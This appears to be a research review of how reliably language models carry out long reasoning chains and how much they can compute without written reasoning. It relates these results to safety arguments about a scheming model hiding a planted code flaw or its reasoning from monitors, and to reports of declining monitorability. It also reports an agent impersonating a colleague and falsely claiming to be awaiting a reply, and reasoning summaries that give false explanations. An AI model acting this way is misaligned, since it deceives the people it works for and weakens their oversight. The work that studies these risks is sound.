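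Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge and was no harder for a small model to understand.

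Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and increasing model size did not prevent this. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and attribute it to the way language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before.

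When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer lowered their accuracy. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was right or wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that did not reason.

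Sinha and colleagues then put many words into a single turn and looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The implied error rates below assume independent errors.

| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

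Without reasoning, none of the models tested could handle more than about six words. However, numbers can be added in any order, so the task is a better test of accuracy over many operations than of long chains in which each step depends on the last.

Even a good model like GPT-5 was far from completing a million dependent steps. With an error rate of 1 in 9,800 steps, it would complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, about once in $10^{46}$ attempts.

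### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed all 1,048,575 moves with GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model that does not write a long chain-of-thought. They called the model separately for each move, giving it the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, and software passed that position to the next call.

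For every move, the system collected several answers and accepted the first one to get $k$ votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues observed error rates on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these chances of completing the puzzle:

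| Required lead $k$ | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (accept the first answer) | About 1 in $10^{456}$ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

They used a lead of 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

Voting is cheap only if it happens often. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves before a vote, almost every answer would contain an error, and the answers would rarely match. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, such a system would cost more than 10,000 times as much as one that votes on every move. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from a majority vote over complete answers.

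Voting also fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. The system therefore discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had read one of the stacks from the wrong end and taken the bottom disk for the top one. If the model had misread the stack more often than it read it correctly, more voting would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

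Meyerson and colleagues broke the problem into steps themselves. They made each step a single move and put the strategy in every prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. They report that this is the strategy models suggest most often when they aren't given one. But the experiment did not test whether a model could choose the steps, write the prompts and set up the voting itself.

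The strategy and the small steps account for much of the success. At one error per thousand moves, GPT-4.1 mini would complete the 255 moves of an eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time without voting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, failed on puzzles of about that size when it had to work out several moves at a time. Giving models the algorithm didn't help in Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, but there the model had to carry out the whole algorithm in one long text and keep track of the disks itself.

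In a smaller experiment, the models found the decomposition themselves. Some calls to GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. But multiplication has a well-known decomposition, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether every important problem has a suitable one that can be found at a reasonable cost.

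### When short examples are enough

A model's training data rarely contain chains as long as the ones it will need, so it has to generalize to longer ones. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove when a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent does this. The model tracks a state through a series of instructions, as in the cup problem, and its training data show the state after each instruction.

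The result depends on whether each change of state has a single possible cause. A task is *simply transitive* if, for any two states, exactly one instruction leads from the first to the second. Suppose each instruction rearranges five cups, and the model writes down their full order every time. This task is simply transitive because only one of the 120 possible rearrangements turns a given order into another. If the model instead writes down only the position of the cup that hides a ball, the task is no longer simply transitive, because 24 different rearrangements would move the ball from position 1 to position 3.

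Huang and colleagues prove that training on short problems of a fixed length has different effects in the two cases:

- For simply transitive tasks, the model also solves problems of length up to about $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the greatest length their setting allows and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- For tasks like following the ball, it generalizes only to a constant multiple of the training length.

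The difference comes from attention. To write the next state, the network has to attend to the current state and the next instruction and ignore everything else. Training concentrates attention sharply on these two places in the simply transitive case, but in the other case some attention stays on other instructions that could have had the same effect. A little stray attention is harmless in a short text but becomes a problem as the text grows. In experiments, networks trained on a six-position cycle, which is simply transitive, generalized to much longer problems than networks trained on rearrangements of five objects.

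Self-training can make up for the weaker result. The model solves problems somewhat longer than those in its training data, trains on the chains it wrote, and can then solve problems twice as long. Ten rounds increase the length about a thousandfold. This weakens the view that someone must supply the steps, since for such tasks people only need to provide short examples.

These are also the first proofs that gradient descent can teach a transformer to use written steps to solve a problem that is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. But they cover only tasks in which every step applies the same small rule to the current state and one new instruction, not problems that need new kinds of steps as they get longer or a search among possible steps.

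György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, are more pessimistic about current training methods in general. They argue that reliable deduction needs *exact learning*, which requires a correct answer to every valid input. Ordinary training instead minimises the average error on data like the training data, so a model can do well by using shortcuts that fail on other data. They cite experiments in which transformers perfectly answered new examples generated like the training data, but did no better than chance on examples of the same problem generated another way. In others, on addition and multiplication, no model generalised perfectly to longer numbers.

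Good average performance does not guarantee correct answers on unfamiliar inputs, but a system that votes on each step can tolerate a model that is sometimes wrong. At every step, the model only has to be more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, which is a much weaker requirement than always being right. Voting would still fail if the model relied on a shortcut that is consistently wrong on some kind of input.

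### Newer models on long problems

Tests from 2026 show that accuracy still falls as reasoning gets deeper. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight reasoning models a list of facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A typical rule is that p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) both hold. The model had to decide whether a given statement followed, so guessing would be right half the time. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so the model never had to choose between rules.

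The depth of a problem is the number of rules on the longest path from the statement to a fact. Most models were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20.

The problems are longer than their depth suggests. A rule can have several conditions, each with rules of its own, so the proof branches. At depth 22 a typical problem takes up 62,000 tokens, and a provable statement depends on every rule and fact in it. Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, barely enough to copy the problem out once. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might help. It would probably help less at depth 10, where a problem has about 2,500 tokens, although the Qwen3.5 models ran out of tokens even there.

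Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested depth separately from length by asking four open models questions that required different depths of reasoning about the same texts of roughly 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy was 86% when the answer was a single fact and 68% at depth 10. When the text was 133 tokens long, the models found a single fact 99% of the time. Both longer texts and deeper reasoning therefore caused errors.

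Some of the behaviour resembles what Shojaee and colleagues saw in 2025. The written reasoning stopped getting longer as the problems got deeper, except in the Qwen3.5 models. Many models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, whether or not it could. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. In 21 others, the summary listed a provable fact as the missing one. A monitor that read these summaries would often have seen a correct answer with a false explanation.

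Agents that use tools do better on long tasks than the formula for independent errors predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that required a series of requests to online services, such as renewing an expired login and then retrieving a reading. The models completed 93% of individual subtasks. They completed 74% of chains of 20 subtasks when chains that no model passed were excluded, and 61% when they were included. Multiplying the success rates of the subtasks gives only about 41%.

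Part of the gap arises because a chain of 20 subtasks often required fewer than 20 successes. The grader checked only the final result and the earlier subtasks that result depended on, and successful runs typically made 14 calls. Among chains that at least one model passed, 77% of failed runs had done the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the final answer, so the failures don't look like an accumulation of small errors.

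More open-ended tasks remain hard. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 77 long tasks at a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the Prolog test, did best overall. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 17. In the first 40 steps of long runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's. The paper describes long-horizon execution as a central bottleneck, but the tasks also require planning and technical knowledge, so a low score does not show which of the three was missing.

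### Length as a safeguard against deception

A safety argument could still rely on length if a dangerous plan had many steps and a single slip would expose it. With 700 such steps, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would have about an even chance of completing the plan, but one with 99.99% would succeed 93% of the time. Anyone making this argument therefore needs a reason to expect the error rate to stay high. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since larger models and written reasoning both made much longer tasks possible.

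A model trying to hide a flaw in a program can also test its code and correct mistakes before anyone reviews it, so only the errors it misses would matter. Even a fairly unreliable model could complete a long plan if it can divide the work into small steps and check each one, as Meyerson and colleagues did for Tower of Hanoi. Working this way would usually leave more text for a monitor to read.

Short but unfamiliar problems may be a better safeguard, since models in 2025 failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle but completed much longer Tower of Hanoi solutions. But this safeguard has the same weakness as the argument from missing steps, because much of what deception requires is familiar. For instance, planting a flaw in ordinary software mostly uses skills that developers train models to have.

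## What running code fixes, and what is left for the model to learn

Many failures on long problems happened because the model made mistakes carrying out steps it understood. An interpreter almost never makes such mistakes, so a model that can run code should fail less often, as long as it writes the right program. Simply giving a model an interpreter makes this hard to confirm, because the model then writes code instead of prose and another program does the computation. Experiments from 2026 separate the effects of these two changes.

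### Finding the next term of a hidden formula

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026; first titled *Tool Building as a Path to Superintelligence*) introduces a task in which the computation grows while the method stays the same. A hidden formula is a long list of terms. Each term has its own switch and covers three of 12 data bits, and it equals 1 only if the switch and all three bits are on. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. At depth $g$, the model gets the first $g$ terms and 32 labelled examples, and must name the three bits in the next term.

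In these examples, the next term's switch is always on, all later switches are off, and the earlier ones are on or off at random. Let $a_j$ be the switch of term $j$, and let $M_j(v)$ be 1 if its three data bits are on. The label is then

$$y = a_1M_1(v) \oplus \dots \oplus a_gM_g(v) \oplus M_{g+1}(v),$$

where $\oplus$ means addition modulo 2. Only the last term is unknown, so the model can calculate the rest and subtract it. Suppose that bits 4 and 9 are off in one example, the label is 0, and the known terms with their switches on cover bits {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4, 5}. These terms equal 1 and 0, so the missing term must equal 1 to make the total even. All three of its bits are therefore on, which rules out bits 4 and 9. There are 220 possible sets of three bits, and 32 examples almost always leave only one that fits.

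The design blocks the obvious shortcuts. Koplow and colleagues drew each term at random, so the earlier terms don't help predict the next one. The labels don't help without the earlier terms, which scramble them. If three known terms have their switches on, the label matches the missing term's value half the time, to within 0.04 percentage points. This guarantee applies only to single examples, and several together might reveal more, so Koplow and colleagues also simulated solvers that lacked some of the information. None could do the task from depth 31 onwards.

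The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each named the right three bits at high reasoning effort, with and without a tool for running code.

| Model | Depth | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
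| Claude Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing would succeed about once in 220 attempts. Four of Sol's requests at depth 255 ended in server errors, and counting them as failures lowers its score with code to 88%.

At depth 127, about half of the known switches are on, so a model has to evaluate roughly 2,000 terms across the 32 examples. If one error makes the answer wrong, a model that gets 1 in 580 terms wrong would succeed 3% of the time at this depth and 66% of the time at depth 15. Opus's results were close to this, while Sol's accuracy fell more steeply. The terms don't depend on one another, so "depth" measures the number of operations more than the length of a chain of reasoning.

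Four smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 or 30 billion weights, failed much earlier. Without code, even the best was close to chance by depth 31. With code, the two that Alibaba had trained to reason at length stayed accurate, and the larger one was nearly perfect. Code also helped the other two, but their accuracy still fell with depth.

Code might help only because writing a program leads the model to a better method, or because the extra turns let it reconsider. To test this, Koplow and colleagues let the two Qwen3 reasoning models solve a step at depth 31 with code, then turned off code execution and gave them the next step. The models could still read the successful program and its output, and could revise their answer three times. The smaller model got 0.2% right at first and 0% after revising, and the larger stayed at 0.4%, no better than guessing. A correct program did not help these models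 when they had to carry it out themselves. Koplow and colleagues did not repeat this test on the frontier models.

The benchmark supplies the correct earlier terms at every step, so it doesn't show that a model could reconstruct a whole formula. At 98% accuracy per step, a model would get 255 terms in a row right only about 0.6% of the time. But it could test each proposed term on the examples and try again if it didn't fit. The success rate with code also stayed high as the problem grew, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's search method requires.

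### Running a program and imagining its output

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, used a wider range of problems to separate the effect of writing code from that of running it. Their 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, finding routes through graphs and hard optimisation problems. Each model attempted every problem in three ways: reasoning in prose, writing a Python program and working out its output in text, and having a computer run that same program.

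Six models, most of them small or older, averaged 17.2% accuracy when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they wrote code and simulated it, and 48.8% when a computer ran the code. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from running the code. In 33.1% of cases, running a program gave the right answer and simulating the same program did not, while the reverse happened in 1.6%. When running a program gave the right answer, the model that wrote it could work out the output itself only about a third of the time.

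Newer models gained less from execution in a smaller test:

| Model | Prose | Code, simulated by the model | Code, run by a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

The figures for Opus are hard to compare, because they cover 330 of the 350 problems for prose but only 158 and 138 for the two kinds of code. Even so, the gap would plausibly narrow as models get better at working through a program without running it. It should widen again on larger problems, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at depth 127 in Koplow and colleagues' task when it couldn't run code.

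### A memory that the model can consult

In experiments at Apple in 2025, Malach and colleagues gave a much simpler tool to state space models, whose internal memory has a fixed size. The tool could only move a pointer through the text and read the symbol there, so the model still had to carry out every step of the calculation.

After training on additions of numbers with up to five digits, Mamba, a model of this kind, added 1,000-digit numbers without error. It also learned to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers, and remained accurate when the longer number had 1,000 digits. Without the tool, or with only a single call to it, models generalized little or not at all to longer additions. Transformers with the same tool did much worse than Mamba. One trained on numbers of up to ten digits correctly multiplied 20-digit numbers by a single digit 79% of the time,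 and had almost no success with much longer numbers.

Tower of Hanoi was harder. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba runs solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles. This is still a considerable extension, since 12 disks need about 16 times as many moves as eight.

Malach and colleagues also trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size to repair programs spread over as many as 16 files. The transformer did better on small programs when both learned from another AI agent's records. On programs larger than any in training, Mamba kept more of its accuracy if its training records showed an agent repeatedly running the code and fixing a few files at a time. Mamba failed on large programs if the records showed an agent reading every file and then writing all the changes at once.

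In all these experiments, the training data supplied the procedure. A model with a general code interpreter doesn't need to execute a procedure itself, but it still has to come up with one.

### Stating the problem and choosing a method

A model with an interpreter still has to state the problem correctly, choose an algorithm, divide up the work and detect wrong results. Anyone defending the per-pass hardness argument would have to show that one of these tasks is too hard to learn. The theorems about parity don't show this, because a program can easily compute parity once the model has identified the problem.

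In Tong and colleagues' tests, more than half of the answers were wrong even when a computer ran the code, so much is left for the model to learn. Of the failures they classified, 70% were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. Another 9% ran out of time, which can happen when the model picks a slow algorithm. The rest were syntax errors and crashes. Every method scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting tasks. These models can write a sorting program, so they probably failed the sorting tasks because they misunderstood what the answer should look like.

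An interpreter can't detect that a program answers the wrong question. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to list a company's "churned" customers from a database. The request doesn't define "churned", so the agent counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days. The company uses a different definition, so the query runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

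Koplow and colleagues' task avoids these difficulties because the prompt describes the form of the hidden formula and provides the examples. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) is closer to an engineer's situation. An agent has to work out what an unknown electronic circuit does by choosing inputs and observing the outputs, then design an efficient replacement. Across 18 circuits, the average score for correct behaviour was 24.6%. It rose to only 30.9% when the agents knew the circuit's purpose and the role of each connection. Sixteen submissions scored above 99% but failed at least one test. The agents had to decide when they had seen enough, and many seem to have stopped too early.

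### Planning errors and execution errors in long tasks

Studies of long agent tasks try to determine whether agents fail because of bad plans or poor execution. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores the plan separately, so a failed run after a good plan points to a problem with execution. Other studies search the records of complete runs for the mistake that caused the failure.

Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, mostly using models from 2025. As they added subtasks, success dropped sharply beyond a certain length, rather than falling steadily, and that length varied by type of task. Planning and memory errors became the main causes of failure as the tasks got longer. In one example, an agent migrating a database ran commands that each worked, but it deleted the backup before it had finished copying the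 data.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models then classified 6,967 mistakes from the programming and computer-use runs.

Bad actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the most common type, at 45% of all mistakes, and planning errors made up 24%. These counts overstate how often execution is the original problem, because only about a third of the bad actions were new mistakes and the rest followed from something that had already gone wrong. Among reasoning errors, 69% were new. Reasoning and planning errors together made up 46% of the first mistakes in a run, the largest share. Two models sorted new mistakes from consequences,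 and their labels matched only moderately well, so these shares are approximate.

One mistake also made the next much more likely. In programming, 3% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those after a wrong step. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. The formula $p^T$ assumes independent errors, which would not produce this pattern.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that early choices are also important in environments where nothing is random. Agents that judged one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. Agents that compared where different sequences of steps would lead stayed on a correct path for longer, and often recovered when they left it. Software around the model can make this comparison, so part of the planning can also move outside the network. The software has to predict the consequences of each step,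 which is easy in a puzzle but often difficult in an office or a laboratory.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents that made a first mistake went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time. In 38.5% of cases they never acknowledged the mistake. They usually noticed it only after an error message, and in about one run in seven they caught it without one.

Programming agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of those runs, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents that operated computers usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, and they had less feedback on whether an attempted repair had worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

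Sometimes the agent has the necessary information and doesn't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Claude annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one, so the exact figures depend on one model's judgement.

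The study describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The chat program carried out the agent's commands throughout. Going back to an earlier saved state would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again.

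Models can, however, learn to notice mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a run, and even the best succeeded in fewer than a third of the programming and computer-use runs. They then trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion weights, on runs with labelled mistakes, and it did better than the much larger models. When Scout chose among several attempts by the same agent, success on a set of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2% without any change to the agent.

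### A proof that a computer checked

A program can verify a mathematical result with almost complete certainty. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude.

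The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), so nobody could check it by reading. If Claude had made mistakes at the rate Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on sums, 1 in 9,800, a proof of this length with one step per line would contain about 1,800 mistakes. With Lean, a model's error rate doesn't matter as long as the model keeps correcting its mistakes until the checker accepts every step.

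Checking the proof took far less time than the six weeks of work on it. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result the day after its release.

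Lean cannot check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the one that mathematicians care about, but people had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, more than a year before anyone had a proof. Reviewers confirmed that Alpöge's files prove this statement and assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

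Alpöge also chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

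The human contribution was therefore mainly to state the problem and set the general direction, while Claude found crucial steps and Lean verified the argument. This makes it risky to assume that models will remain unable to choose a method or divide up the work. But the published accounts rely on Alpöge's description of the collaboration, and they don't show how far Claude would have got without his direction.

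Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a checker this reliable. For example, a model that had hidden a flaw in a program could not run a test to see whether a suspicious reviewer would believe its explanation. It would have to judge that itself or try the explanation on another model, and either judgement could be wrong. A safety argument based on this difficulty would assume a lack of reliable feedback, not a limit to what a forward pass can compute.

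## How much can current models do without writing any steps?

A monitor can read any plan that a model writes down or turns into a program. The weaker form of the per-pass hardness argument rules out only scheming that leaves no trace in the text, so it depends on how little a model can work out before it writes anything. In early 2026, the best model in a large comparison could, without writing any steps, answer questions that take people about three minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, can do considerably more.

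### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) summarise their paper *Think Fast* in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and safety topics such as steganography and reasoning about scheming. Prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from reasoning in text before answering.

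The researchers measured a question's difficulty by how long a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times from human examples. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}}.$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of answering a question that takes a person time $t$, and $a$ sets how quickly that chance falls as questions get longer. The model's no-CoT time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the chance is one half.

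For GPT-5.5, $h$ was about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even at the slowest rate in the interval, it would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues compare this with Kwa and colleagues' estimate for software tasks where models can write out their reasoning. That horizon doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning.

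A second measure of difficulty does not use human times. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the measure is the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5 could answer, without writing any steps, half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days, so the slow growth does not seem to come from errors in the human times.

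The figure for a single model is much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to about an hour. Some questions test memory more than reasoning, which could inflate the horizon. But answering immediately is unusual for models trained to reason at length, so better prompting might improve their results.

### A large jump with GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra on competition mathematics before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This increase is slightly more than three doublings, which would take over three years at the rate Ward and colleagues measured. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

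According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a wider AISI report published in December estimated that Astra can do, without writing any steps, work that would take a student who is good at competition mathematics about 40 minutes, and that no earlier model got above about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a general decline in the properties that let people oversee these systems. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

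*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports the *Think Fast* researchers' results for Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. These high scores made the horizon hard to calculate, because the suite has too few long questions to show where Astra starts to fail. The fitted curve gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, but the data could not set a meaningful upper limit.

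To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had almost completely solved instead gave 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that the imaginary failures largely produce the upper end of the interval, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. Even 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes projected for 2028, and the best guess is close to the projection for 2030.

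A horizon of 19 minutes doesn't mean that Astra can answer everything that takes a person less time than that. The fitted curve is shallow, with $a \approx 0.55$. It gives Astra an 80% chance on questions of a minute and a half, and still a 26% chance on tasks of two hours. The results also vary enormously from one kind of task to another:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
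|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Open-ended questions about strategic scheming | 36% | 85% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

On the 16 benchmarks where a usable horizon could be estimated separately, Astra's ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on monitoring another agent's actions. The median was two or three minutes, but this excludes the benchmarks on which Astra hardly ever failed.

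OpenAI also found that when Astra was free to reason in text, its chains-of-thought were usually shorter and less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that it seemed to have less need to put its reasoning into words. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, most of the difference in informativeness disappeared for longer chains, although some remained in a few tests.

### Recalling one fact to find the next

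The time a person needs to answer a question is a poor measure of how many dependent steps a model can do in one pass, because a question can take a person a long time without requiring a long chain of reasoning. Multi-step recall is a more direct test. Answering "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" takes two steps, or hops. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can recall that element 86 is radon.

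Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a set of such questions from facts that models already know. The questions combine unrelated facts, so a model is unlikely to have seen the whole question before. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
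| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to write the start of Gemini's answers and count any visible reasoning as a failure.

Models do better when they can recall the facts in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The second set of questions used slightly different facts, but most of the drop probably comes from the extra step, which can't begin until the sum is known.

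Chains are also easier when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop and repeated the problem several times. It then made no mistakes on two or three hops and answered over 75% of four-hop questions correctly. Astra made no mistakes on the lookup task in *Think Fast*, even with ten hops. When all the tables are visible, a network could in principle combine them in pairs, as in the cup problem, and follow ten hops in four rounds. It can't easily do this with facts stored in its weights, because which fact it needs to retrieve depends on the result of the previous hop.

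Subramani (2026) wrote new recall questions to find out whether Astra's results came from having seen the test problems in training. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 24 prompts at least 20 times, and the records showed no reasoning tokens. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the person after whom an airport is named, and the questions identified the airport in increasingly roundabout ways:

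| The airport serves... | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

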